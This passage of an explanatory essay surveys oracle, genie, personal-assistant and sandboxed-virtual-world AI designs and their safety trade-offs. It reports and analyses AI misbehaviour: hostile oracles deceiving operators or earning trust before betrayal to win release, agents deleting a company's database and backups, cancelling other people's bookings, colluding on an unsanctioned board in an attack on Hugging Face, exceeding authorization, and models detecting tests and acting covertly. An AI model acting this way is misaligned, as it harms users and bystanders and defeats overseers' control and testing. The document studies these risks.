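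The same problem arises with several oracles. If the operators are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They would have checked the 32 messages that each oracle can send, but not the 1,024 combinations. If nobody can score the first half until the second arrives, both oracles gain from sending halves of a message that gets them released. Combining answers is safe only if people can verify and reward each one before they ask for the next.

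An oracle restricted to short answers can still do damage if the list it chooses from contains a bad option. Suppose it uses ten bits to pick one of 1,024 drugs, and one of them is a slow poison that passes every quick test. A random choice would pick the poison about once in a thousand times, but a hostile oracle could pick it every time. With only ten bits, the oracle can't invent a plan of its own, but it can still choose the worst one that people have put on the list.

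Since people read the answers, a low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own predictions come true, for instance by naming a small company whose share price then soars. The safe questions are those whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle says anything. The two designs therefore suit different questions:

| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
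| How much rain will fall here next month? | Yes | Yes, as one of 1,024 amounts |
| How will each of 5,000 shares perform next week? | Yes, for a week in which nobody reads the forecasts | No, because the answer is too long |
| Which share will do best next week? | Yes, with the same condition | Risky, because the answer may make itself true |
| Will this drug work? | Only if someone tests the drug whenever the answer stays hidden | Yes, if someone tests the drug whatever the answer is |
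| Which of these 1,000 research projects is the most promising? | Only if an automatic system can fund and judge the projects | Yes, if people fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then compare them |
| How can we cure cancer? | Only if a machine can score the answer | Only in small steps that people can check one by one |

Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves suggested the comparison with a random project, which lets the judges rely on their subjective opinion of which project went better. Both designs handle the question about cancer badly, and many of the questions people would most like to ask resemble it.

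### Testing advice from a hostile oracle

If neither design fits the question, people have to decide whether to trust an answer that they can't fully check. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed practising this on chess, where machines are already superhuman. A player gets advice from an oracle that is much better at chess. The oracle is either friendly and aims for the player to win, or hostile and aims for the player to lose. The player knows how likely each type is but not which one is giving the advice.

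Developers would first train AI systems in all the roles over millions of games, using the methods that produced the chess program AlphaZero. Human players could take over as advisees later. The most informative result would be the probability of friendliness below which a good player ignores the oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of future oracles than one of 20%. To see whether the advice makes a difference, the player would choose a move before hearing the oracle, then either keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggests.

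A game with doors shows why a good record may not be enough to justify trusting an oracle. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize and the rest nothing, and the player opens two doors in turn with the oracle's advice. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A hostile one never would, because it could not make up for that loss afterwards, so a player who finds the great prize can trust the next suggestion. This changes if the great prize is worth £100 and another door hides a trap that costs the player £1,000, but only if opened second. A hostile oracle could then give up the £100 to earn the trust it needs for the trap, so a good first answer is no longer evidence that the oracle is friendly. Likewise, a hostile oracle could answer a thousand small questions correctly to earn trust on one that matters much more.

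*Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses a less obvious way an AI could do harm. In its model, a decision-maker has to choose whether to give a treatment, with help from an AI whose alignment is unknown. A hostile AI can always report that some useful evidence is worthless. The decision-maker then never gives the treatment and gains nothing from the AI.

Volunteers tried an informal version of the chess test in November 2023, with people in place of the oracles. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a fairly weak player faced a computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. That liar had planned to give good advice until late in the game and then betray him, but the computer collapsed before he got the chance. The liar had also made up a warning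 that the player's queen might get trapped, which turned out to be correct and saved the player from a serious mistake.

The player had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to work out who was lying. He could recognize good suggestions that he would not have found himself, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use an oracle without being sure of its goals. The honest adviser did less well. He once recommended a strong move that gave something up to simplify the position, and everyone was too suspicious to follow it. Miller and colleagues had predicted this problem. The best moves can look strange to people, so a friendly oracle may have to suggest moves that look good as well as being good.

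The gap in skill was wider in the second game. A player new to chess had one honest adviser and two liars, all much stronger than he was, and he lost. He was short of time and made the decisive blunder on a liar's advice, although the honest adviser had objected. Two games with human advisers are weak evidence, but the results fit the idea that people find it harder to judge advice as the gap in skill between them and their advisers grows.

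Miller and colleagues also saw dangers in their proposal. Developers who learn to outwit a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a superintelligent one. If researchers moved on from chess to engineering, a hostile oracle would design bridges with well-hidden flaws, and someone might later build one by mistake or on purpose.

### Asking the oracle how to govern it

Bussmann defines Oracle AI as aligned and truthful, which rules out hostile advice. Even so, the plan to let it design its own governance scheme depends heavily on the people around it.

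The developers ask the first question, and an oracle that respects the questioner's intentions will design a scheme to prevent whatever they consider abuse. A company might consider it abuse if a competitor used the oracle to overtake it, and a government might feel the same about a dissident who used it to organize protests. Until the scheme is in force, the developers are also the only people with access to the best adviser in the world. In Bussmann's entry, nothing obliges the developers to carry out a scheme that takes this advantage away from them.

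It isn't clear who could check an oracle's answer about how it should be governed. The counterfactual design doesn't help, because a scheme for governing the oracle only matters if people read it. A low-bandwidth oracle could pick one of 1,024 schemes that people had drafted themselves, but the results might take decades, and the world can't adopt a random second scheme for comparison. People could first try out parts of a scheme on weaker oracles. They could also publish it and let the people likely to lose from it look for flaws, since they would have good reason to search hard. But a fair-looking scheme wouldn't show that the oracle is aligned, since a hostile oracle would propose one too. A hostile oracle would probably have the most reason to deceive people on this question, because control over itself is the most valuable thing it could win.

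An endorsement from the oracle would also affect whether the scheme works. If people believe the oracle, its prediction that "nearly every country will join this treaty" could persuade nearly every country to join. That may be welcome, but the oracle would then be influencing the decision as well as predicting it.

Truthfulness gives no protection against malicious users. If a poisoner asks which poison a coroner is least likely to find, a truthful oracle that understands the question names the poison. The oracle could refuse, but it would have to judge people's purposes, which requires more than telling the truth. The poisoner could also split the request into questions that a nurse or a crime writer might ask.

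Limiting an oracle AI to very short answers only slows down a malicious user, who can ask for a harmful computer program ten bits at a time. A one-megabyte program has 8 million bits, so it would take 800,000 questions, or a little over nine days at one question a second. Any limit on answer length must therefore also come with limits on how many questions a person can ask and how many people can pool their answers.

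A workable scheme would probably need rules about who may ask what. For example, three people from different organizations might have to approve every question about dangerous germs. That would stop a lone attacker, but it would also slow down doctors during an epidemic. Someone would also need enough power over the developers to make them follow the rules.

### Whether chatbots are oracles

According to Genewein and colleagues, a question-answering language model that interacts with a lasting world is already an agent, even though it looks like an oracle. Its actions are pieces of text, and it has fewer ways to affect the world than other agents do. Because the world doesn't start afresh after each answer, a user who gets bad advice on Monday comes back on Tuesday with different beliefs and questions.

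*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), by contrast, treats a model that turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards as a mere inference engine. The model becomes part of an agent when someone puts it in a continuing loop of observing, reasoning and acting. The two views are compatible if one is about the program and the other about its effects, since readers can remember a program's responses even if the program stores none of them.

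Most chatbots do keep something. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates several kinds of persistence, from remembering a conversation to holding on to passwords after the conversation ends. Each addition moves a chatbot further from the definition of an oracle:

| What the chatbot has | What it can affect | Does it fit the definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory and no tools | Its reader, through one answer | Yes |
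| Memory of the current conversation | Its reader, through a series of answers | Yes, but early answers can prepare the reader for later ones |
| Memory of past conversations | The same reader over months | Yes, but without the reset that some researchers recommend |
| Web search | Outside computers, through the requests it sends | Not strictly |
| Stored passwords and tasks that continue while the user is away | Accounts, files and other people | No |

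By this standard, the simplest chatbots are oracles, but products that book travel or edit a company's files are not. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds much better public evidence that today's agents can finish limited tasks than that they can handle responsibilities for weeks or months. A chatbot can stop being an oracle by taking on such limited tasks, long before it can reliably handle longer responsibilities.

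Training on people's ratings also makes chatbots nearly the opposite of the counterfactual oracle, because it rewards answers that somebody has read and liked. Freezing a model after training limits this problem, but a new version may learn from users' reactions to the previous one.

In 2017, Sarma and Hay thought that the question-answering systems of the time were poor models for research on oracles because they worked in such different ways. IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had little in common with Wolfram Alpha, which relies on a large collection of carefully organized data. That objection is weaker now that so many chatbots are built on similar language models. Researchers could give the same model different memories, tools and message lengths to see which increase its influence. They would also have to count what users do on its behalf, because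 a programmer who runs code from a chatbot without reading it gives the chatbot most of the powers of a genie.

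## Genie AI and Personal Assistant AI

A genie is an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. If its owner tells it to repair a roof, it repairs the roof and then does nothing until somebody asks for something else.

Genie AI, in Bussmann's *60+ Possible Futures*, is an aligned AGI that only grants wishes. Its developers first wish for the wisdom to use it responsibly. The developers of his oracle similarly begin by asking how to govern it, but the wish is riskier because the genie has to make its developers wiser, while the oracle can only describe what a wiser person would do. The genie might use a reading list, ten years of hardship or brain surgery. Its developers also have to word the wish before they have that wisdom.

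### A mother in a burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a man in a wheelchair who can't rescue his elderly mother from a burning building but owns an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen result occurs. The device doesn't understand English, so he shows it a photograph of his mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building.

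What he gets depends on the ways in which she could leave. Suppose there are three (the numbers are invented, and the device is slightly simpler than Yudkowsky's):

| How she leaves | Chance without the device | Distance from the centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A firefighter carries her out alive | 1 in 100 | 30 metres |
| She falls from a window and dies | 1 in 1,000 | 25 metres |
| An explosion throws her body across the street | 1 in 100,000 | 100 metres |

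If he asks for more than 20 metres, the device resets time until one of the three happens. The firefighter is by far the most likely, so his mother survives about 91% of the time. If he asks for more than 50 metres, to keep her clear of the smoke, he is certain to get the explosion. The device carries out the wish literally, without malice, and a more demanding wish leaves fewer harmless ways to grant it.

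Yudkowsky gives the device a Regret Button and has it treat any future in which the user presses the button as extremely bad. The button is meant to protect the user, but the device only has to make sure that he doesn't press it. In the story, a burning beam kills him before he can. Yudkowsky concludes that "no wish is safe" with such a device.

An AI that followed the man's intention would know that he wanted his mother alive and unhurt. Bostrom thought that a genie should ideally work this way, but some cases would still be difficult. The quickest rescue might take the firefighter away from a child two floors up. The man was thinking only of his mother and had no intention concerning the child, so the AI has to guess what he would want if he knew. (Coherent Extrapolated Volition AI would have to make such guesses for all of humanity.)

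A genie could also give a preview by describing what it will do before doing it, and the man could then reject the explosion. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace points out that a preview of anything complicated has to be a summary. If a plan has 10,000 consequences and the preview mentions 20, a consequence chosen at random has a 0.2% chance of appearing, so the genie has to pick out the ones the user would care about. A genie that suspects the man might care about the child can mention the child, but one that is wrong about his values and doesn't know it will leave the child out. Previews help most when the genie knows it is unsure what the user values.

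A preview is also worthless if the AI then does something else. For today's agents, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes separate measures of whether the finished work meets the user's goal and whether the agent followed its own stated plan. An agent can succeed on either measure and fail on the other, for example by reaching the goal through steps the user never approved.

### Present-day genies

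In their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan collect three cases from that year in which agents pursued a task in ways their users didn't want. In April, an agent on a routine job for a company ran into a problem and deleted the company's database and all its backups. The July case was the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, an agent reportedly got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose measuring such behaviour with a "genie coefficient", the distance between what an agent does and what the person meant.

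Three anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested it more systematically with 205 simulated tasks based on the actions available on an iPhone. Each task combines a simple request with unstated requirements that the agent can discover by exploring the simulated environment. For instance, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably wants to keep current projects and anything without a backup. Deleting the largest old files would free the most space but might destroy irreplaceable work.

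GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Everyday performance is probably better, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every task that all the models passed, and newer models have appeared since the test in February 2026. But the researchers also kept only tasks that at least one leading model could complete perfectly, so impossible demands didn't cause the failures.

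Commercial pressure could make the problem worse. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) compares two imaginary genies. Developers train Westly to make people believe that it has granted their wishes. Eastly weighs the likely harm before it grants, refuses or changes a wish. In this model, Eastly can do less harm in the long run and still seem less useful, so customers who judge by how satisfied they feel would choose Westly. The argument is mathematical, and nobody has shown that the market works this way, but developers do train chatbots on users' ratings.

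### Are genies more dangerous than oracles?

Bostrom's oracle only answers questions, his genie acts when someone asks it to, and his sovereign acts all the time. He agreed that a genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, but doubted that danger increases from one type to the next as clearly as it seems to.

Oracles, genies and sovereigns can each do the work of the others. If people follow an oracle's instructions step by step, they and the oracle together do what a genie would do. A genie given the command "run this country well from now on" is effectively a sovereign, and a sovereign acts as a genie if its only goal is to obey its owner's next command. The types therefore have much the same capabilities and differ mainly in how people try to control them.

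Containment also works less well for a genie, which needs access to a roof to repair it. Bostrom suggested that owners worried enough to confine a genie might do better to ask it for a blueprint and build what they want themselves.

He also argues that oracles and genies give great power to whoever asks the questions or makes the wishes, with little protection against a foolish or cruel owner. A well-designed sovereign could provide that protection, because nobody could hijack it once it was running and its makers could build in precautions against foolish use. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in Grace's reading group, made a similar point when he argued for an AI independent enough to refuse a genocidal command. Another member suggested requiring several people to approve a command together, as with the launch of a nuclear weapon, but worried that a clever AI could turn them against one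 another.

A comparison from finance in the same discussion supports Bostrom's doubts. Automated trading systems, which act by themselves like small sovereigns, have lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Human bankers, who made the decisions themselves but relied on numbers from unsuitable risk models, may have lost hundreds of billions in the global financial crisis. But the bankers controlled far more money, so the totals don't show which arrangement is safer for a given amount of power.

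There are at least two good replies to Bostrom. First, somebody has to decide to turn one type into another, and a law or a careful company could prevent that. Second, a genie stops after every command, which gives people repeated chances to notice a fault. Suppose a fault causes permanent damage on the tenth command, and people have a 20% chance of noticing it at each of the nine pauses before that. They will then catch it in time with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. A sovereign with the same fault might never pause. But pauses don't help people catch a fault they can't recognize, which is the kind they should expect in a machine much cleverer than they are.

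The pauses also slow a genie down, just as waiting for people slows a tool. Grace worried that closely supervised AIs might not be able to compete with more independent ones, especially if the supervision mostly serves to prevent unlikely disasters. Sovereigns could therefore replace genies even if genies are safer.

### An assistant for every human

In Bussmann's Personal Assistant AI, every human has a superintelligent assistant. All the assistants must follow clear constraints and laws, and they keep each other in check. An assistant could be a pure genie that only responds to requests. If it has standing instructions, such as renewing its owner's insurance every year at the best price, it is partly a sovereign with a small domain.

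This scenario differs from one in which a single AI serves everyone. In Lawful AI, another of Bussmann's entries, constraints and human rights limit what an AGI may do, but no second AGI restrains it. Users might not notice the difference, because one AI could hold eight billion private conversations at once. The difference would matter if that AI started giving bad advice, because anyone who wanted a second opinion would get it from the same AI.

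Present-day assistants are more limited than a genie AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Early versions of Siri and Alexa don't meet this definition because they used narrow AI to recognize speech and sort requests into types. The definition doesn't require superintelligence, and the condition about the user's expectations rules out purely literal obedience.

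Gabriel and colleagues expect assistants to take on many roles, from planner and tutor to counsellor and companion. They argue that an assistant has to respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. These could easily conflict:

| Role | What the user might want | What the developer might want | What other people might want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | The cheapest flight | A commission from an airline | Less noise and pollution |
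| Tutor | A finished essay by Monday | A subscriber who keeps coming back | Doctors and engineers who know their subject |
| Research assistant | Quick results on a dangerous germ | No scandal | No epidemic |
| Companion | Someone to talk to at 3 a.m. | More hours of use | Friends who still have time for them |

The gym booking was a conflict of this kind. The agent served its user well but treated everyone else in the class badly, so better obedience would have helped only if the user cared about the others. Gabriel and colleagues want principles for such cases to come from fair deliberation in society and to include laws, norms and ethical standards. But developers have more direct influence, because they train the assistants and can change them at any time.

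### Why the assistants might keep each other in check

Bussmann doesn't explain how the checks would work. The argument probably needs four premises:

1. The assistants are of similar strength.
2. They do not collude.
3. Defence is not much harder than attack.
4. The laws bind them all.

If all four hold, anyone who uses an assistant to do serious harm will face many other assistants that are willing and able to stop it.

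People's assistants are unlikely to be similarly strong without rules to enforce it. A rich user could rent a thousand times as much computing power as a poor one, and developers can keep their strongest systems for themselves, sometimes for good reason. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full capabilities. This precaution also left most people with a weaker assistant than the testers had.

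Strictly, the argument requires only that the strongest assistant be weaker than the others combined. But the others have to act together, which makes the premise about collusion harder to satisfy. The assistants must cooperate well enough to stop an offender, yet never cooperate against the people they serve.

The evidence on this is mixed. According to METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack, and the other 500 didn't prevent it. At the simulated mathematics conference, by contrast, some agents opposed the cheating. Neither group consisted of superintelligent assistants with different owners. Still, the agents in the Hugging Face case started working together without an order from a common owner.

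Whether defence can keep up with attack depends on the kind of harm. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding gives people ever more power to improve the world and to damage it. Suppose that eight billion people have assistants and one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths. That is 8,000 people, and if the other assistants stop 99.9% of them, 8 succeed. Stopping 99.9% of burglars would be an excellent result, but eight engineered pandemics could end civilization.

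Superintelligent assistants might defend well against hackers, because they could find and repair software faults before anyone exploited them. Defending against germs is harder. An assistant could design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still need months to make billions of doses, and the disease would be spreading in the meantime.

Laws have to cover every assistant, and even 99.9% coverage would leave eight million uncovered. Anyone who can download a model can also try to remove its safeguards, and countries may not agree on the rules. A law is also a kind of wish, since it puts into words what lawmakers want and leaves out much that they take for granted. A superintelligent assistant could obey tax law to the letter and still find a way for its owner to pay no tax. For the laws to work, assistants would have to follow their intent, and somebody would have to settle what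 that intent was.

### When the checkers are copies

The balance argument also depends on whether the assistants' mistakes are related. Suppose five other assistants check every dangerous plan, each misses 10% of them, and a plan goes ahead only if all five miss the danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous plan has a 0.1⁵ chance of going ahead, or one in 100,000.

Few developers can afford to train the most capable models, however, so billions of assistants might be copies of just three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, even if each has learned its own user's taste in music. Say that the three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of all users, that each model has a blind spot for 10% of dangerous plans, and that all copies of a model share its blind spot. The blind spots of different models are unrelated. The results are then very different:

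| Who checks the plan | Chance that all the checkers miss it | Plans that get through, out of a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five assistants with unrelated mistakes | 0.001% | 10 |
| One copy of each of the three models | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Five assistants chosen at random from all users | 0.85% | 8,500 |
| The same, when the plan is in the most popular model's blind spot | 8% | 80,000 |
| Five copies of one model | 10% | 100,000 |

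Five random assistants do worse than three deliberately different ones because they often include several copies of the same model. Adding more random assistants helps only a little. Even if all eight billion assistants checked the plan, the chance of missing a problem would still be at least 0.1%, because there would be only three different opinions among them.

The row with 80,000 plans may be the most realistic. An attacker needs an assistant too, and will probably start by finding a request that the most popular model doesn't recognize as dangerous. Half of the possible checkers then share that weakness. The attacker can also practise in private on a copy before trying the plan on anyone else.

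Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equally large firms that would be just as concentrated. Here, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that number is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 2.6. A world with eight billion assistants could therefore have the equivalent of fewer than three independent ones, which is much closer to a single AI serving everyone than the scenario implies.

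Choosing checkers from different developers would reduce the problem but not remove it. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models probably share blind spots. The true figures for three models would then be worse than those in the table.

### Personal superintelligence

Of the plans large companies have announced, Meta's sounds most like Bussmann's scenario. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a statement dated 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised to bring a personal superintelligence to everyone and let people direct it towards what they value. By contrast, he claimed, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He expected people's main computers to be glasses that pick up what their wearers see and hear.

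Zuckerberg based his case on the progress made since two hundred years ago, when 90% of people were farmers growing food to survive. He credited that progress to individuals who pursued their own aspirations. This is a fair argument for spreading access widely, but it doesn't show that one company should supply all the assistants. Unlike a plough maker, that company could observe its customers and change the product after they had started using it.

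The statement also leaves out half of Bussmann's scenario. Zuckerberg acknowledged "novel safety concerns" but didn't describe laws that would bind the assistants or a way for them to check each other. If Meta supplied everyone's assistant, the assistants would probably be copies of a few related models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it might prefer an assistant that steers its owner towards an advertiser's product.

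Goldman (2025), a reporter at Fortune, described Zuckerberg's Instagram video about the plan as an underwhelming pitch from a company spending billions on AI. Her colleague Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, focused on how Meta might retreat from its well-known practice of letting people download its models. Zuckerberg now wrote that the company would have to be careful about which ones it released. Each choice would weaken a different part of the balance. If Meta keeps its models private, it controls everyone's assistant, but if it releases them, it can't ensure that the laws bind every copy.

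In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama 4 models. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a model that people can download, and Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers for open models. In September he revealed that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI went further and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization, a basic requirement for any genie or assistant.

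Many people already use the simpler assistants. OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one in seven people on Earth. Some of them may only have asked for a recipe, so the figure doesn't measure how many people rely on an assistant to manage part of their lives. Companies have also been adopting agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

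Adoption is the part of the scenario that has advanced furthest, but only about one person in seven used OpenAI's products weekly, though some of the others used a competitor's. The assistants were not superintelligent. Laws applied to the companies that made them, but no common rules governed what assistants everywhere could do, and no general system existed in which one person's assistant watched another's.

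### Risks

Misuse would be the most ordinary danger, because so many people would have access to an assistant. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users used an assistant for fraud, that would be 1.2 million people. Gabriel and colleagues expect more autonomous assistants to make serious misuse easier, since a user can hand over a whole plan instead of asking for help with each step. Providers can block a user's account after a fraud, but that would be too late if the user had released a germ.

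Dependence would build up slowly and might look like success for years. Someone whose assistant handles taxes, travel and disputes with neighbours may gradually forget how to manage without it. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish this practical reliance from emotional entanglement, which is more likely when an assistant seems human and has a lot of information about its user. Either kind would make it harder to switch off a faulty assistant. A fault in a popular model could also leave hundreds of millions of people without help at once.

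People without assistants would be at a disadvantage in dealing with those who have them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is already more persuasive than human experts, so a tenant who negotiated alone against a landlord's assistant would probably get a poor deal. In Bussmann's scenario every human has an assistant, which avoids part of this problem. But a landlord who could afford a hundred times as much computing power might still win most arguments.

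Providers could change the private advice that a large part of humanity receives, an influence that no newspaper or government has had. If a small change in wording altered the decisions of 1% of 1.2 billion users, it would affect 12 million people, and each would see only an ordinary answer. A provider might make such a change for money or by accident, or a small group might use one to seize power. Independent inspectors could look for these changes, but they would need access to the models and a sample of the advice.

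Some harms could arise even if every assistant worked well and every user meant well. Suppose that 200 families want to eat out on Friday in a town with 300 free tables. Each assistant tries to reserve three tables to keep its family's options open. The first 100 assistants take all 300, so the other 100 families stay home while 200 tables sit empty. A family that told its assistant to reserve only one table would lose its choice of restaurant and hardly improve the outcome for anyone else.

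Gabriel and colleagues call such cases collective action problems, but they also think assistants could find common ground that people have missed. The restaurant problem disappears if all the assistants agree to book one table each. Landlords' assistants could use the same skill to agree on higher rents, so the rules would have to distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Tests of a single assistant wouldn't reveal either kind, so Gabriel and colleagues want researchers to study how assistants behave in large numbers and how they affect society.

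## Sandboxed Virtual World AI

In Sandboxed Virtual World AI, people develop AGI inside a sealed virtual world, watch what the inhabitants come up with, and copy the technology and culture they like. For example, if a virtual city ended its traffic jams with an unusual kind of road toll, a real city could try the same toll. People don't ask this AI for anything, unlike an oracle, which answers questions, or a genie, which carries out commands.

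*60+ Possible Futures* puts virtual humans in the sandboxed world but leaves open whether they are the AGI or only live alongside it. If the virtual humans are as capable as real ones, they are AGIs themselves, and the world might contain millions of them.

Several other designs and scenarios also involve simulations:

| Design or scenario | Who is inside? | Who runs it? | What is it for? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
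| Sandboxed Virtual World AI | AGI and virtual humans | People | Inventions and culture |
| Ordinary test environment | The AI under test | Its developers | Measuring what the AI can do or tends to do |
| Oracle in a virtual world | The oracle | Its operators | Safer answers |
| Human Simulation AI | Most of humanity | An AGI | Working out how people behave |
| Simulated Paradise AI | Trillions of simulated people | An AGI | Maximizing human value |
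| Virtual Zoo-keeper AI | Simulated human minds | An unaligned AGI | Keeping human minds in existence |

An ordinary test environment usually lasts only as long as a task, and the AI in it already knows a lot about the real world. Sarma and Hay list an oracle in a virtual world as one safeguard. People would still ask that oracle questions, whereas the inhabitants of Bussmann's world may not know that anyone exists outside it. In the last three scenarios in the table, humans live in the simulation and an AGI runs it.

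### Chalmers and the leakproof world

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered how people could survive an intelligence explosion. An AI with a robot body would compete with humans for space and energy, and could hurt them. An AI in a virtual world could act freely without directly affecting our world, and people could study it in many situations before deciding whether to let it out. The AIs might even build smarter AIs inside the virtual world.

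Ideally such a world would be "leakproof", meaning that nothing gets out. Chalmers concluded that this is impossible, or at least pointless:

1. A virtual world is useful only if people can observe it.
2. What they observe affects what they do.
3. People control the exits.
4. An AI that understood people well enough could therefore behave in ways that lead them to open an exit.

An inhabitant of a virtual world could manipulate people just by being observed, much as an oracle could through its answers. Chalmers thought the makers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well as out. They shouldn't talk to the inhabitants, give them human texts or build any exits (he called this rule "no red pills", after the film *The Matrix*). They should also avoid odd features that make the world look designed. Even so, a superintelligence might find clues the makers had overlooked,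 or act on the possibility that it had makers.

He had sounded more hopeful in a talk the year before. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, he argued that evolution inside a virtual world was the most plausible and safest way to reach superintelligence. By 2010 he thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would, but he still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the AIs would be easier to contain. If they turned out to be benign, people could open the world gradually, starting with limited communication.

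### Cannell's test of character

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) instead proposes using virtual worlds to find out which AI designs are altruistic. Small societies of AIs would grow up in a world with little technology, cooperating and competing until one AI had the power to decide everyone's fate. In one version, the winner can either sacrifice itself to bring the others back to life or rule forever and leave them dead.

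Human judges would score the AIs' conduct and could inspect their thoughts. Afterwards, the judges could show the losers several finished worlds and ask which they would like to live in. If many losers chose a winner's world, that winner had probably treated others well.

The simplest worlds could be text adventures. Cannell would mostly use fantasy settings, where magic stands in for technology. A spell that destroys a city can reveal how an AI would use something like a nuclear weapon, without teaching it any nuclear physics.

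One weakness is that the judges wouldn't be testing the AI that people eventually use. An AI raised in a world of wizards wouldn't have learned what it needs to help in a hospital, so the plan ends with training another AI of the same design outside the sandbox. Cannell thinks a mind is shaped above all by the data it learns from, so it is risky to assume that the new AI will turn out like the one the judges tested. Testing each design in many worlds would help, because a design that produced kind AIs in all of them would be more likely to do so in ours.

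### Ignorant enough to be safe

Bussmann's scenario demands more than Cannell's test because people want to use what they find. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The virtual world is rich enough for useful discoveries.
2. Its inhabitants don't learn that it is virtual, or don't act on it.
3. Watching it is safe.
4. People can check an invention before they adopt it.

How rich the world has to be depends on what people hope to copy:

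| What people copy | What has to match the real world |
| --- | --- |
| A mathematical proof | Only the rules of logic |
| A board game | What people find fun |
| A road toll | How drivers respond to prices |
| A bridge | Gravity, materials and weather |
| A drug | Chemistry and the human body |

Simulating physics in detail would take an enormous amount of computing. As Chalmers pointed out, the makers could save most of it by giving the world simple physics and running the minds separately, as video games do. The inhabitants would then find no brains in their heads, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate. They might write good novels, but with no brains to study, they couldn't teach our doctors much about conditions such as strokes.

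Knowledge is a harder problem than computing power. Cannell wants to keep the inhabitants at a primitive level of technology because knowledge would make them dangerous. He says that if Einstein had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. This restriction works for testing the inhabitants' character but not for getting inventions from them, since a society that has never had computers won't design a better one. If the inhabitants do have computers, they will probably have video games too, and sooner or later someone will wonder whether their own world is simulated, a possibility Chalmers takes seriously about ours.

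### Whether the inhabitants find out

Cannell considers the risk of escape close to zero if the makers do their job. The inhabitants would have no word for "computer", and someone who grew up in a cartoon would have no reason to think our world more real than theirs.

Cannell worries more about religion. An AI that expects a god to judge it after death has a reason to behave well even if it is selfish, so the test's judges learn little from its good conduct. This belief can spoil the test even if the AI has no evidence that its world is virtual. The makers would need to invent belief systems that don't reward kindness in an afterlife. Cannell takes some encouragement from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers, but finds that humans have repeatedly come to believe in divine judgement.

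Nobody has built a world like this, but developers regularly put language models in artificial situations, and researchers have studied whether the models notice. Unlike Cannell's villagers, these models have read a great deal of human writing, so the results are more relevant to a world whose inhabitants know enough to invent something useful.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published experiments on this question. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly.

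*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models would do so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But the models were asked directly, so the figures don't show how often they would wonder, unprompted, whether they were being tested.

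Smaller models are worse at recognizing tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried 37 downloadable models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and the best scored 71% on the same kind of measure, compared with 82% for humans. Some recognized tests only by their format. When the researchers included real requests laid out like test questions, and test questions in casual language, the best score fell to 62%. The gap between Chinese and American models seems to be closing, however. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

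### What models do when they notice

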